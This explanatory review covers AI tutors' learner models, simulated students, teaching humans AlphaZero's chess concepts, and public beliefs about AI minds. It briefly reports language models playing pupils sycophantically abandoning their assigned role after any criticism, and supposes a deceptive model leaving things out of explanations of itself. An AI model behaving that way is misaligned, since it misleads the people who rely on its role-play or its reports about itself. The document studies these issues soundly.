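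The model also overestimated the students. They got the next step right about 36 percent of the time, but its average prediction was 69 percent, or 83 percent with the extra information. It was barely better than chance at telling which steps a student would get right. It overestimated them by less when it had to answer only yes or no. The sample was small, with ten students in one subject. The prompts were also deliberately minimal, and a more detailed description of a novice might have worked better.

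A tutor that overestimates a pupil can choose the wrong lesson. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the pupil in the fractions example has the misconception, but the tutor estimates 10 percent. It will set practice, which would produce an average gain of 0.07, instead of giving an explanation, which would produce an average gain of 0.18.

A simulated student also has to respond believably to teaching. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told language models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer, then gave them one of three kinds of feedback. For a student who adds tops and bottoms, relevant feedback would be about common denominators. Misdirected feedback would address some other misconception, and generic feedback would say only that the answer was wrong. They measured how much more often a model switched to the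 right answer after relevant feedback:

score = F(relevant) − ½ × [F(misdirected) + F(generic)]

F is the share of cases in which the model switched. A score of 1 means that the student always responded to the right explanation and never to anything else, and 0 means that the content of the feedback made no difference on average. The table shows some of the results for arithmetic problems.

| Model playing the student | Switched after relevant feedback | After misdirected feedback | After generic feedback | Score |
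|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models playing the pupil seem to have treated any criticism as a cue to solve the problem properly. Those that were better at solving problems unaided were worse at staying in character. This makes them poorly suited to training a tutor. With GPT-OSS-120B as the pupil, a tutor that correctly diagnosed the misconception would succeed only 3 percentage points more often than one that just said "wrong, try again", so practice would do little to teach it to diagnose misconceptions.

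The prompts gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which makes the test harder to pass. Do and colleagues partly dealt with this in another version, where the model first had to explain its wrong answer. The stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, then abandoned the misconception as soon as they got feedback. The researchers didn't compare the models with real pupils, some of whom would presumably also correct themselves after being told to try again. All seven models were open-weight, so stronger commercial models might behave differently.

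Do and colleagues improved two of the smaller models by training them on examples of students who gave in only to relevant feedback. Qwen3 4B's score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions with more finely divided misconceptions. Models trained on one set also improved on the other. But another language model wrote the examples, so the training taught the models to be selective, which is only part of behaving like a real pupil.

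A simulated pupil should also make a mistake only where a real one would. Liu and colleagues trained three small models on algebra errors, such as turning 3(x + 2) into 3x + 2. After training on a single misconception, the models applied it to problems where it didn't belong and got worse at algebra generally. Mixing in correct solutions fixed this, even when they made up only a quarter of the examples. Models that learned ten misconceptions at once, as a tutor might need to, didn't have this problem and could still solve the equations correctly when asked.

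Both kinds of model needed worked steps in their training data, and neither learned the misconceptions from final answers alone, however many examples were used. This makes it hard to train on real pupils' work, because school records usually contain only final answers. Rare misconceptions also turn up too seldom in one school. Between 5 and 80 examples of each, about what a classroom might supply, were too few for the tutor model, and Liu and colleagues expect that developers would have to combine data from many institutions.

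## Do students learn more from AI tutors that model what they know?

An AI tutor might help students even if it treats them all alike, because it can set extra practice, mark it immediately and explain steps at any hour. A trial that compares students who have an AI tutor with students who don't therefore measures the combined effect of everything the tutor does. To find out how much the tutor's model of what each student knows adds, researchers have to compare two versions of the same tutor, only one of which adapts its lessons to the student. Many trials have tested AI tutors as a whole, but very few have tested the learner model separately.

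Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much students' scores vary. With a gain of 0.2 SD, a student in the middle of the class would score higher than about 58 percent of the class.

### Do AI tutors help?

Tutoring programs produced results comparable to human tutoring long before language models, according to reviews by VanLehn (2011) and by Ma and colleagues (2014) cited in *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). Many of these programs modelled what students knew, but they also gave step-by-step feedback and extra practice, so their success doesn't show which of these features helped.

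Results for language models are more mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collects 14 randomised trials that gave only some students AI, then tested all of them without it. The average gain from having had AI was 0.19 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Individual estimates ranged from a loss of 0.19 SD to a gain of 0.86 SD.

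Two of the 14 trials were in school mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some Turkish high school students plain GPT-4 for practice and others a version that offered hints instead of answers. The LearnLM Team (2026) had classes in Sierra Leone use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks.

Two newer trials took place in universities. Contractor and Reyes let undergraduates use ChatGPT while they spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay on it. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly assigned each class to start immediately or wait a term.

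| Trial | Students | Test without AI | Difference from students without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | 839 in all groups | Exam after practice | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | 839 in all groups | Exam after practice | −0.01 SD |
| LearnLM Team | 1,423 | After eight weeks | +0.26 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Same day | +0.28 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 205 | One week later | +0.21 SD |
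| Li and colleagues | 7,200 | Course exams | +0.32 SD |

The last trial is the largest, but its estimate is imprecise (0.06 to 0.59 SD) because it assigned whole classes rather than individual students. The average class used AI in three ways, such as coaching, exam practice and role-play, and Li and colleagues say they had too few classes to tell which uses helped. Four of the 25 instructors also read the chat logs to "see where people are getting tripped up", so some of the gain in their classes may have come from the instructor understanding the students better.

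Northcutt and colleagues at the company Handshake AI compared AI tutors with human ones. They gave 2,383 people questions in the style of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Each person then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, before taking a second test. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, about one and a half to two extra questions out of 27. Human tutoring raised scores by 0.6 points more than AI tutoring. By the study's standard, the two were close enough to count as equivalent overall, but not on the verbal questions alone.

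Every tutor in that study, human or AI, saw which questions the student had got wrong, so we can't tell from the results whether this information helped. Students also took the second test at the end of the same session, so it didn't measure how much they would remember later.

Other well-known trials made different comparisons. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class in university physics. The LearnLM Team (2025) worked with Eedi, a mathematics platform for secondary schools, to compare an AI tutor with both pre-written hints and human tutors. Tutor CoPilot, by Wang and colleagues (2025), advises a human tutor during the lesson. Harootonian and colleagues accept the physics trial and Tutor CoPilot as evidence that language models can improve learning, but point out that such studies measure the effects of teaching, not how the model chose what to teach.

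### Better practice, worse exams

The Turkish students who had plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than those with no AI. But they did 17 percent worse on the exam, which they took without it (Bailey, 2026, *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*), probably because they had asked for answers and copied them during practice. The version that gave hints prevented nearly all of this loss, but it didn't raise exam scores above those of students with no AI.

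Contractor and Reyes explain how the same AI tool can help or harm learning. A student learns by reading about a topic and by writing about it, and the writing is also graded. AI can make her reading more productive by explaining whatever she doesn't understand. But it can also do the writing for her. Her own effort then no longer improves her grade, so she puts in less and learns less.

In an invented example, a student has 20 practice problems. Each one she works through adds a point to her exam score, even if she gets it wrong, and each one she copies adds nothing. A good hint makes a problem worth 1.2 points.

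| | Problems she works through | Right answers in practice | Points added to her exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| AI that gives answers | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| AI that gives hints | 20 | 14 | 24 |

The AI that gives answers looks best on practice scores alone, but it is the worst of the three for exam scores.

Something similar happened with the undergraduates' essays. Students who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in essays rated 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing unaided, they did slightly worse than students who had never had it. Students who used it mainly for explanations kept most of their advantage on the knowledge test. But the students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the group that had it do the work was only a handful of people, 9 percent of the users.

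Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use give firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, students who got hints, guidance or a structured way of working scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than students who used the same AI freely. Bassner and colleagues (2026) ran one of the other two, with 275 programming students. A tutor designed to guide students and ordinary ChatGPT both improved their work on the exercise, but neither group learned more than students with no AI.

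Copying also distorts a learner model's estimates. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, one right answer would raise the program's estimate of the chance that a pupil has the skill from 50 to 82 percent. If he copied the answer, the estimate shouldn't have moved, and the program may skip a lesson he needs.

### Changing only how the tutor picks problems

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a learner model that accounts for this problem and tested what it added. Their program taught Python to high school students in Taipei. For each student, it estimated how well they could do at the start of a topic, how well they could do after all the practice available, and how fast they were learning.

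The program kept many guesses about these numbers and gave more weight to those that fitted what the student did. Nearly everyone's first attempt at a programming problem fails, so the program didn't rely on right and wrong answers alone. A language model also judged how many of his attempts were serious and whether he asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. The program then simulated many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and set the first problem in it. It repeated the process after each problem, taking into account how he did.

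The trial lasted five months. All the students had the same video lessons and the same chatbot, and they solved about the same number of problems. For half the students, the program chose the difficulty of each problem, while the other half followed a fixed order from easy to hard. The final exam was on paper, without devices. Students with the fixed order averaged 31.8 points, and those with the adaptive order averaged about 35.5. After adjusting for differences in students' backgrounds, the gain was 0.15 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.28.

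The result is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. The main analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. As planned, Chung and colleagues excluded students who missed the exam or whom they suspected of cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students because the adaptive program started a month late for them and worked for only about half of their course. That reason is sensible, but including the final-year students reduces the gain to about 0.11 SD, and it is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

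Beginners gained about 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. A fixed order that suits the average student probably suits beginners worst. The difference between the two groups wasn't quite statistically significant, though.

Students with the adaptive order spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, which could account for nearly all of their gain. Chung and colleagues caution that they didn't assign study time at random, so they can't be sure it caused the gain. If it did, the learner model helped by keeping students working on problems of the right difficulty. It couldn't have helped by correcting particular misconceptions, because it estimated only each student's overall ability.

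The adaptive group also got somewhat harder problems, which might help any student. Chung and colleagues looked for this effect in an earlier pilot that had set the difficulty at random, and found no clear benefit on average. But that analysis covered just 28 students, too few to rule out a benefit. A better check would give each student in the comparison group a sequence the program had chosen for someone else. Both groups would then get the same mix of problems, and only the fit between problem and student would differ.

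A second comparison group could follow a crude rule, such as "after a quick success, make the next one harder". If this group did as well as the group with the full learner model, the three estimates would add little.

Few other experiments come this close to isolating the effect of a learner model. Chung and colleagues surveyed earlier trials of adaptive sequences and found that most changed several things at once or used a weak comparison. In their own trial, they also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style among guided discovery, structured repetition and acting like a fellow student, and found no clear difference in exam scores.

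### Telling the tutor what the student has got wrong

A more direct test would give one tutor the right diagnosis of a student's misconception and withhold it from another. None of the trials with real students described here did this. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) did it with simulated students in *MisconceptDialogue*, partly because it would be wrong to deliberately give a struggling child's tutor a false diagnosis.

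The tutors were five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. GPT-5-mini played a student with a particular misconception in mathematics. After the lesson, the simulated student tried a new problem, and a language model judged whether it succeeded.

| What the tutor knew | Success on the new problem |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation | 78.5% |
| That the student had made a mistake | 77.9% |
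| That, and its own guess at the misconception | 81.3% |
| The true misconception | 76.6% |
| The true misconception and a recommended way to teach it | 80.6% |
| A false misconception of the same general type | 80.8% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of about 5 percentage points, but it found no sign that a true diagnosis worked better than a false one. The tutors also weren't good at diagnosis. In a separate test, the best of them was right only 55 percent of the time when picking a misconception from a list of 55.

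Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the tutors ignored the diagnosis, the simulated student corrected itself no matter what the tutor said, or the judge missed real differences. It is plausible that the student would have corrected itself anyway, since Do and colleagues found that language models playing pupils tend to do so after almost any criticism. Lee and colleagues reply that their simulated student solved only 6.6 percent of the problems without tutoring. This shows that the student needed some tutoring, but not that the tutoring had to address the right misconception.

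In another experiment, changing how the researchers defined success affected the success rate more than changing the tutor, the teaching strategy or the diagnosis. They scored the same 2,250 conversations in several ways. When the student's answer had to match the expected one exactly, 42.1 percent of the lessons succeeded. When a language model judged the answer and could give credit for sound reasoning, 81.3 percent did, a difference of 39 points.

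When the two methods disagreed, it was usually because the language model accepted an answer that exact matching had rejected. This happened in 949 conversations. In 222 of them, the answer was the right number in a different form. In the other 727, the language model gave credit for a paraphrase or for reasoning.

Human raters' judgments were much closer to the language model's than to those from exact matching. The raters accepted 88 percent of a sample of 100 clear conversations, while exact matching accepted 52 percent, so exact matching seems too strict for this purpose. But the raters were judging what a simulated student wrote at the end of a lesson, so their agreement doesn't show that a real student would have learned anything.

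The gap between the scoring methods was about the same when two stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did the tutoring. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the test of true and false diagnoses with these models, so a more capable tutor might still make good use of a diagnosis. But having a diagnosis may not be enough, since Harootonian and colleagues found that language models in the circle game could mark what a student probably didn't know without teaching any better.

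### What would show lasting learning

A trial with real students could give everyone the same tutor and vary only the learner model. The tutor would get an estimate of what the student knows in one group, an estimate of what another student knows in the second, and no estimate in the third. To avoid harming students in the second group, the researchers could let the mismatched estimate affect only low-risk choices, such as the order of the problems.

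The students would then take a test without AI, which removes the benefit of copying. Asking them how much they learned is a poor substitute for this test. In the essay trial, access to ChatGPT raised test scores but not students' ratings of their own knowledge, and Li and colleagues found better exam results but no clear change in course ratings.

Some of the testing has to come later, because a test on the day could give the wrong impression in either direction. In the essay trial, the advantage on the knowledge test was 7.2 percentage points on the day and 3.9 a week later. In a trial of 69 young programmers by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), those given AI help did far better while they had it, no better on a test straight afterwards, and perhaps somewhat better a week after that. Both trials were too small to measure such changes precisely.

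The test should also include problems unlike those in the lesson, to see whether the learning transfers. A pupil who has practised 1/2 + 1/3 may only have memorised that the answer is 5/6. One who understands fractions can also explain that 2/5 must be wrong because it is less than 1/2, one of the numbers being added.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 SD, such a trial would need about 700 students in each group, nearly twice as many as Chung and colleagues had in their main analysis. If half of the gain fades before a later test, it would need about 2,800 per group. Good data on students' earlier results would reduce these numbers somewhat.

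The tutoring would cost little, since an hour's session with the cheapest AI tutor in *StudentBench* cost about 7 cents. Bringing students back for a later test is more expensive. Contractor and Reyes paid students $50 for attending both sessions and $5 for attending only one, and 97 percent returned.

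## Can machines teach people things that no person knows yet?

AI tutors mostly teach what people already know, such as Python or fractions, so a human teacher can check the lessons. But some machines are better than any person at a task, and nobody can yet teach everything those machines have learned.

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that Google DeepMind puts the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), many commentators thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. The move turned out to be critical, and AlphaGo won the game.

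Experts later worked out some of what the move achieved. One, quoted in *Learning to Play*, explained that the stone worked with others on the lower side to create potential across the centre. This describes the move's effect on the board, but not how AlphaGo chose it or how a person could find a similar move.

### Two gaps

Gweon and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 to distinguish two obstacles to learning from such a machine. One is that people can observe its moves but not the process that produces them. The other is that the machine's concepts may not match people's, so they might not understand the process even if they could observe it. Go players think in terms such as "territory" and "influence", while the network uses patterns of numbers that may divide up the game quite differently.

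A common way to explain a network's decision is to highlight the parts of the input that affected it most, such as the pixels around a bird's wing in a photograph. On a Go board, this might highlight five stones near move 37. A player would know where to look, but not how those stones affected AlphaGo's choice of move.

Researchers can also match a network's internal activity to human concepts, so that the explanation for "bird" mentions feathers and wings instead of pixels. This is closer to how people talk, but the concepts come from a list that people wrote. If the network uses a concept that nobody has, the list can only approximate it with familiar ones. The matches can also mislead, because a network may treat things that people consider different as similar.

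These methods are still useful when people and machines share concepts, which they often do. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without any human games. Labels can also help specialists such as doctors check a machine's prediction in their own terms.

Gweon and colleagues suggest that people may have to learn new concepts for anything beyond the shared ones. They compare this to how young children take years to learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean.

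### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned but no person knew, and to teach them to people. They began with positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. This favoured concepts that the program had learned late in training.

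AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for something in the network's activity that consistently distinguished them. Write *z*⁺ for the activity at a step of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ for the activity at the same step of a worse one. Each is a long list of numbers. A concept is another list, *v*, which gives a weight to each of those numbers. The method finds the *v* that

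minimises Σ |*vᵢ*|, subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The first part of the formula favours concepts that use few of the network's numbers. A list of zeros would always meet the condition, so it doesn't count.

Suppose the network had only three numbers. In this invented example, they are (4, 7, 2) and then (5, 8, 1) in the preferred continuation, and (4, 3, 6) and then (6, 2, 1) in the worse one. The second number is higher in the preferred continuation both times, so *v* = (0, 1, 0) works. The layer the researchers concentrated on has 16,384 numbers.

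This produced many candidate concepts, and the researchers kept only those they could teach to another machine. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed only if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

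They also checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games into the network, then measured how well they could rebuild each concept from the patterns of activity in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed another 27.1 percent. The test is indirect, because a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

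### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster was tested on three or four concepts and first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of the continuations it had considered. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

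| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before the lesson | New puzzles solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around the opponent's king. In one continuation, this allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues think combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

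Another concept was to give up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one, because the opponent could keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook defending that material would be badly placed.

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is statistically significant. That error looks too small. If the score for each concept changed by a whole number of puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but by a smaller margin.

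A bigger problem is that the researchers report no control group for the grandmasters, although they did compare their AI student with one trained on random positions. The lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

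A second group of grandmasters could study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that have no concept in common. If they improved as much as the first group, the concepts taught to that group would not explain its gain. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a similar design for teaching basic chess tactics, in which one group gets useful explanations, another gets placebo explanations and a third gets none.

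Matching AlphaZero's moves also might not help a person win. AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, and it gains nothing by finishing a game quickly. A tired grandmaster may do better with a slightly worse move that leaves less room for mistakes.

Lee (2024) writes in *8 years later* that Go players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as showing that human players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. People can therefore gain something from a machine that doesn't explain itself, though better play alone doesn't show whether they understood the new moves or memorised them.

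A player who has understood a concept should be able to use it in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. The network that this paper examines plays like a grandmaster in standard games but drops towards amateur level when the pieces start in a shuffled order. Some of what a network learns may therefore be too closely tied to familiar positions to count as a general idea.

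### Explaining through conversation

The grandmasters had to work out each concept from example puzzles, which didn't adapt to their misunderstandings. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should teach people through conversation instead. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study and the 2023 proposal with Gweon and Fan.

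In agentic interpretability, a model proactively explains itself to a user over several exchanges. It estimates what the user knows and finds confusing, much like a tutor's learner model, and uses this to decide what to explain next. The aim is for the user to understand the model better.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. By asking questions, it might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It would then set puzzles slightly beyond her ability and introduce one of its own concepts in stages, perhaps with a new word for it. Researchers could test whether she had learned it by asking her if the concept applies in positions she hasn't seen, or by checking whether her rating rises.

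The paper argues for this approach but doesn't test it, and the approach depends on the model being able to explain what it does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't, just as fluent speakers of a language often can't state its grammar. For example, *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports that LoGos, a language model that plays Go, correctly chose the point D17 but called it a "star point", which is the name for the neighbouring point D16. An experienced player would notice this mistake, but nobody would know enough to notice a similar mistake about a concept that was new to everyone.

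*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The explanation also depends on what the user asked, so other researchers will find it hard to reproduce. By contrast, everyone can examine and criticise the same highlighted pixels or concept labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end of each conversation. People could share this summary, but it could still be inaccurate.

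The approach also needs a cooperative model, since a deceptive one could leave things out. Kim and colleagues therefore think that inspecting a model directly may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two methods by changing parts of a model while asking it to explain the effects, as a brain surgeon might talk to a patient who is awake.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

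Mathematics now has a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

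Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A Lean check can confirm that a proof is logically sound, but not that the result is new or important.

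A computer can therefore confirm a theorem before any person understands why it is true. A much simpler theorem shows the difference between confirming and understanding. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove it, suppose it holds for *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and adding it gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so it holds for *n* + 1 too. Since it is true for 1, it is true for every positive whole number.

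A computer can easily check that adding the odd numbers in order from 1 gives square numbers, but a picture explains it better. Each odd number after 1 can be drawn as an L-shaped border of dots that turns one square into the next larger one. Someone who has seen this can try the same thing with cubes, adding a layer of blocks over three faces, and discover that 1 + 7 + 19 = 27 = 3³.

People couldn't see the reasoning behind move 37. They can see every step of the argument in a Lean proof, but they may still not see the idea that connects the steps or how the model found it. OpenAI also published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning, but for only ten of the 372 families.

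Some work has begun on making the results understandable. People edited the manuscript about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, to make it easier to read. OpenAI also plans to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI, and it intends to improve the citations and explanations in future releases, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

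The conversations that Kim and colleagues propose could help here, because mathematicians will get stuck for different reasons. One may need a definition from another field, while another may know the definitions but not see why a step is necessary. Mathematicians also have a safeguard that chess players lack, because a correctly checked theorem remains true even if it is explained badly. A bad explanation could still give a mathematician the wrong idea of why the theorem is true, and she might discover this only when she tried to use the idea on another problem.

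## What do people believe about the minds of the machines they learn from?

A pupil who asks a chatbot about fractions and a mathematician who reads a machine's proof both have to decide how far to trust the result. Their decisions depend partly on what they think the machine is. An intuitive theory of AI is a person's working beliefs about what an AI system is, what it knows and how it will behave. People mostly form these beliefs by adapting what they already know about other things, rather than by taking a course.

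Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, point out that a smart speaker fits neither the category of ordinary object nor that of person. It has no face or limbs and can't move, but it answers questions and holds conversations. In one study they cite, children aged 4 to 11 thought that the voice assistant Alexa could think and feel but not get hungry. They thought a robot vacuum cleaner could have physical experiences but no thoughts. Older children were less likely to treat such devices as if they were alive.

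People's knowledge of objects and agents is a poor guide to machines that differ from both. For example, two connected smart speakers in the same house can share everything that either one picks up, while two people in different rooms each know only what they have seen or heard themselves.

### Two speakers with one memory

Dietz and colleagues based a version of the false-belief test on this difference. They showed 57 adults a video of a man called Scotty. In his office, Scotty tells someone called Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to the dining room and tells a second Paisia that it is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Back in the office, he asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song. In one version of the video the two Paisias are women with phones, and in the other they are smart speakers with the same voice.

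Adults who saw the women mostly expected the first song, because the woman in the office hadn't heard about the change, while those who saw the speakers mostly expected the second. Having several connected speakers at home made no detectable difference, so the adults had probably learned how such devices work in some other way.

The researchers then showed the videos to 131 children aged three to eight. Children's answers about the women correlated with their scores on ordinary false-belief questions (r = 0.66), and they answered much the same way about the speakers. By age five, children expected each speaker to know only what Scotty had told it. Among the oldest children, those with connected speakers at home seemed to be starting to answer differently, but the trend was too weak to be conclusive.

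The children were applying a correct theory of people to something that isn't a person. A three-year-old who doesn't yet understand false beliefs might well choose the second song in both versions, and so be right about the speakers by accident.

Adults could make the opposite mistake with a chatbot. Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that much of what a language model learns from a user lasts only for that conversation or, if the system has a memory, stays with that user's account. Someone who expects a chatbot to share what users tell it, as smart speakers do, may wrongly assume that it still has the correction she gave it yesterday, or that her colleague's chatbot has it too.

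### Machines as reasoners

Adults also have firm views about how machines decide. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 people rated either a typical person or an AI on a scale from 1 (decides by feeling) to 9 (decides by reason). The AI averaged 8.35 and the person 4.33. Another 101 people rated reliance on reason and on feeling separately, so they could say that a decision-maker used both. The pattern was the same.

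Whether people believe they are dealing with an AI or a person may affect how they behave. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject unfair ones. Participants who thought they were playing against an AI came closer to the purely economic choice than those who thought they were playing against a person.

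The paper attributes this to their belief that the AI was rational. Another possibility is that people reject unfair offers partly to punish whoever made them, and see no point in punishing a program.

### How a five-minute video changes the picture

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how easily people's beliefs about language models change. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how language models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and described how they generate text, another as tools and described what they are good for, and the third as companions with intentions of their own.

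Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ratings were correlated.

| Group of capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also included intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

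The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't simply repeating what they had heard. But even these viewers rated the models' emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale. The machine and tool videos didn't change the ratings of mental capacities, but people who saw the tool video trusted the models' answers more than people who saw the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31).

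Nine months later, Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a new sample of 604 people. These participants also answered eight hard questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one answer, Theta said that people can dive at Port Royal and then that the authorities have completely banned it.

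People gave the same answer as Theta 85 percent of the time when it was consistent and 62 percent of the time when it contradicted itself. They were no less likely to agree with its wrong answers than with its right ones. The video they had watched made no significant difference overall, with agreement between 74 and 77 percent in every group. The one exception was that contradictions reduced agreement more among viewers of the machine video, where it fell from 87 to 57 percent.

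A short video can therefore change what people say about a model's mind without much effect on whether they follow its answers. The study measured beliefs within minutes of a single video, so it can't show what years of advertising or daily use would do.

### Which beliefs go with taking advice?

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied the link between belief and reliance in more detail. They asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Each person then saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so it was right only 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time, which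 left their accuracy almost unchanged.

The participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who credited it with more intelligence took its advice more often, and people who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be biased or unpredictable about facts. They add that the result might differ for advice about relationships.

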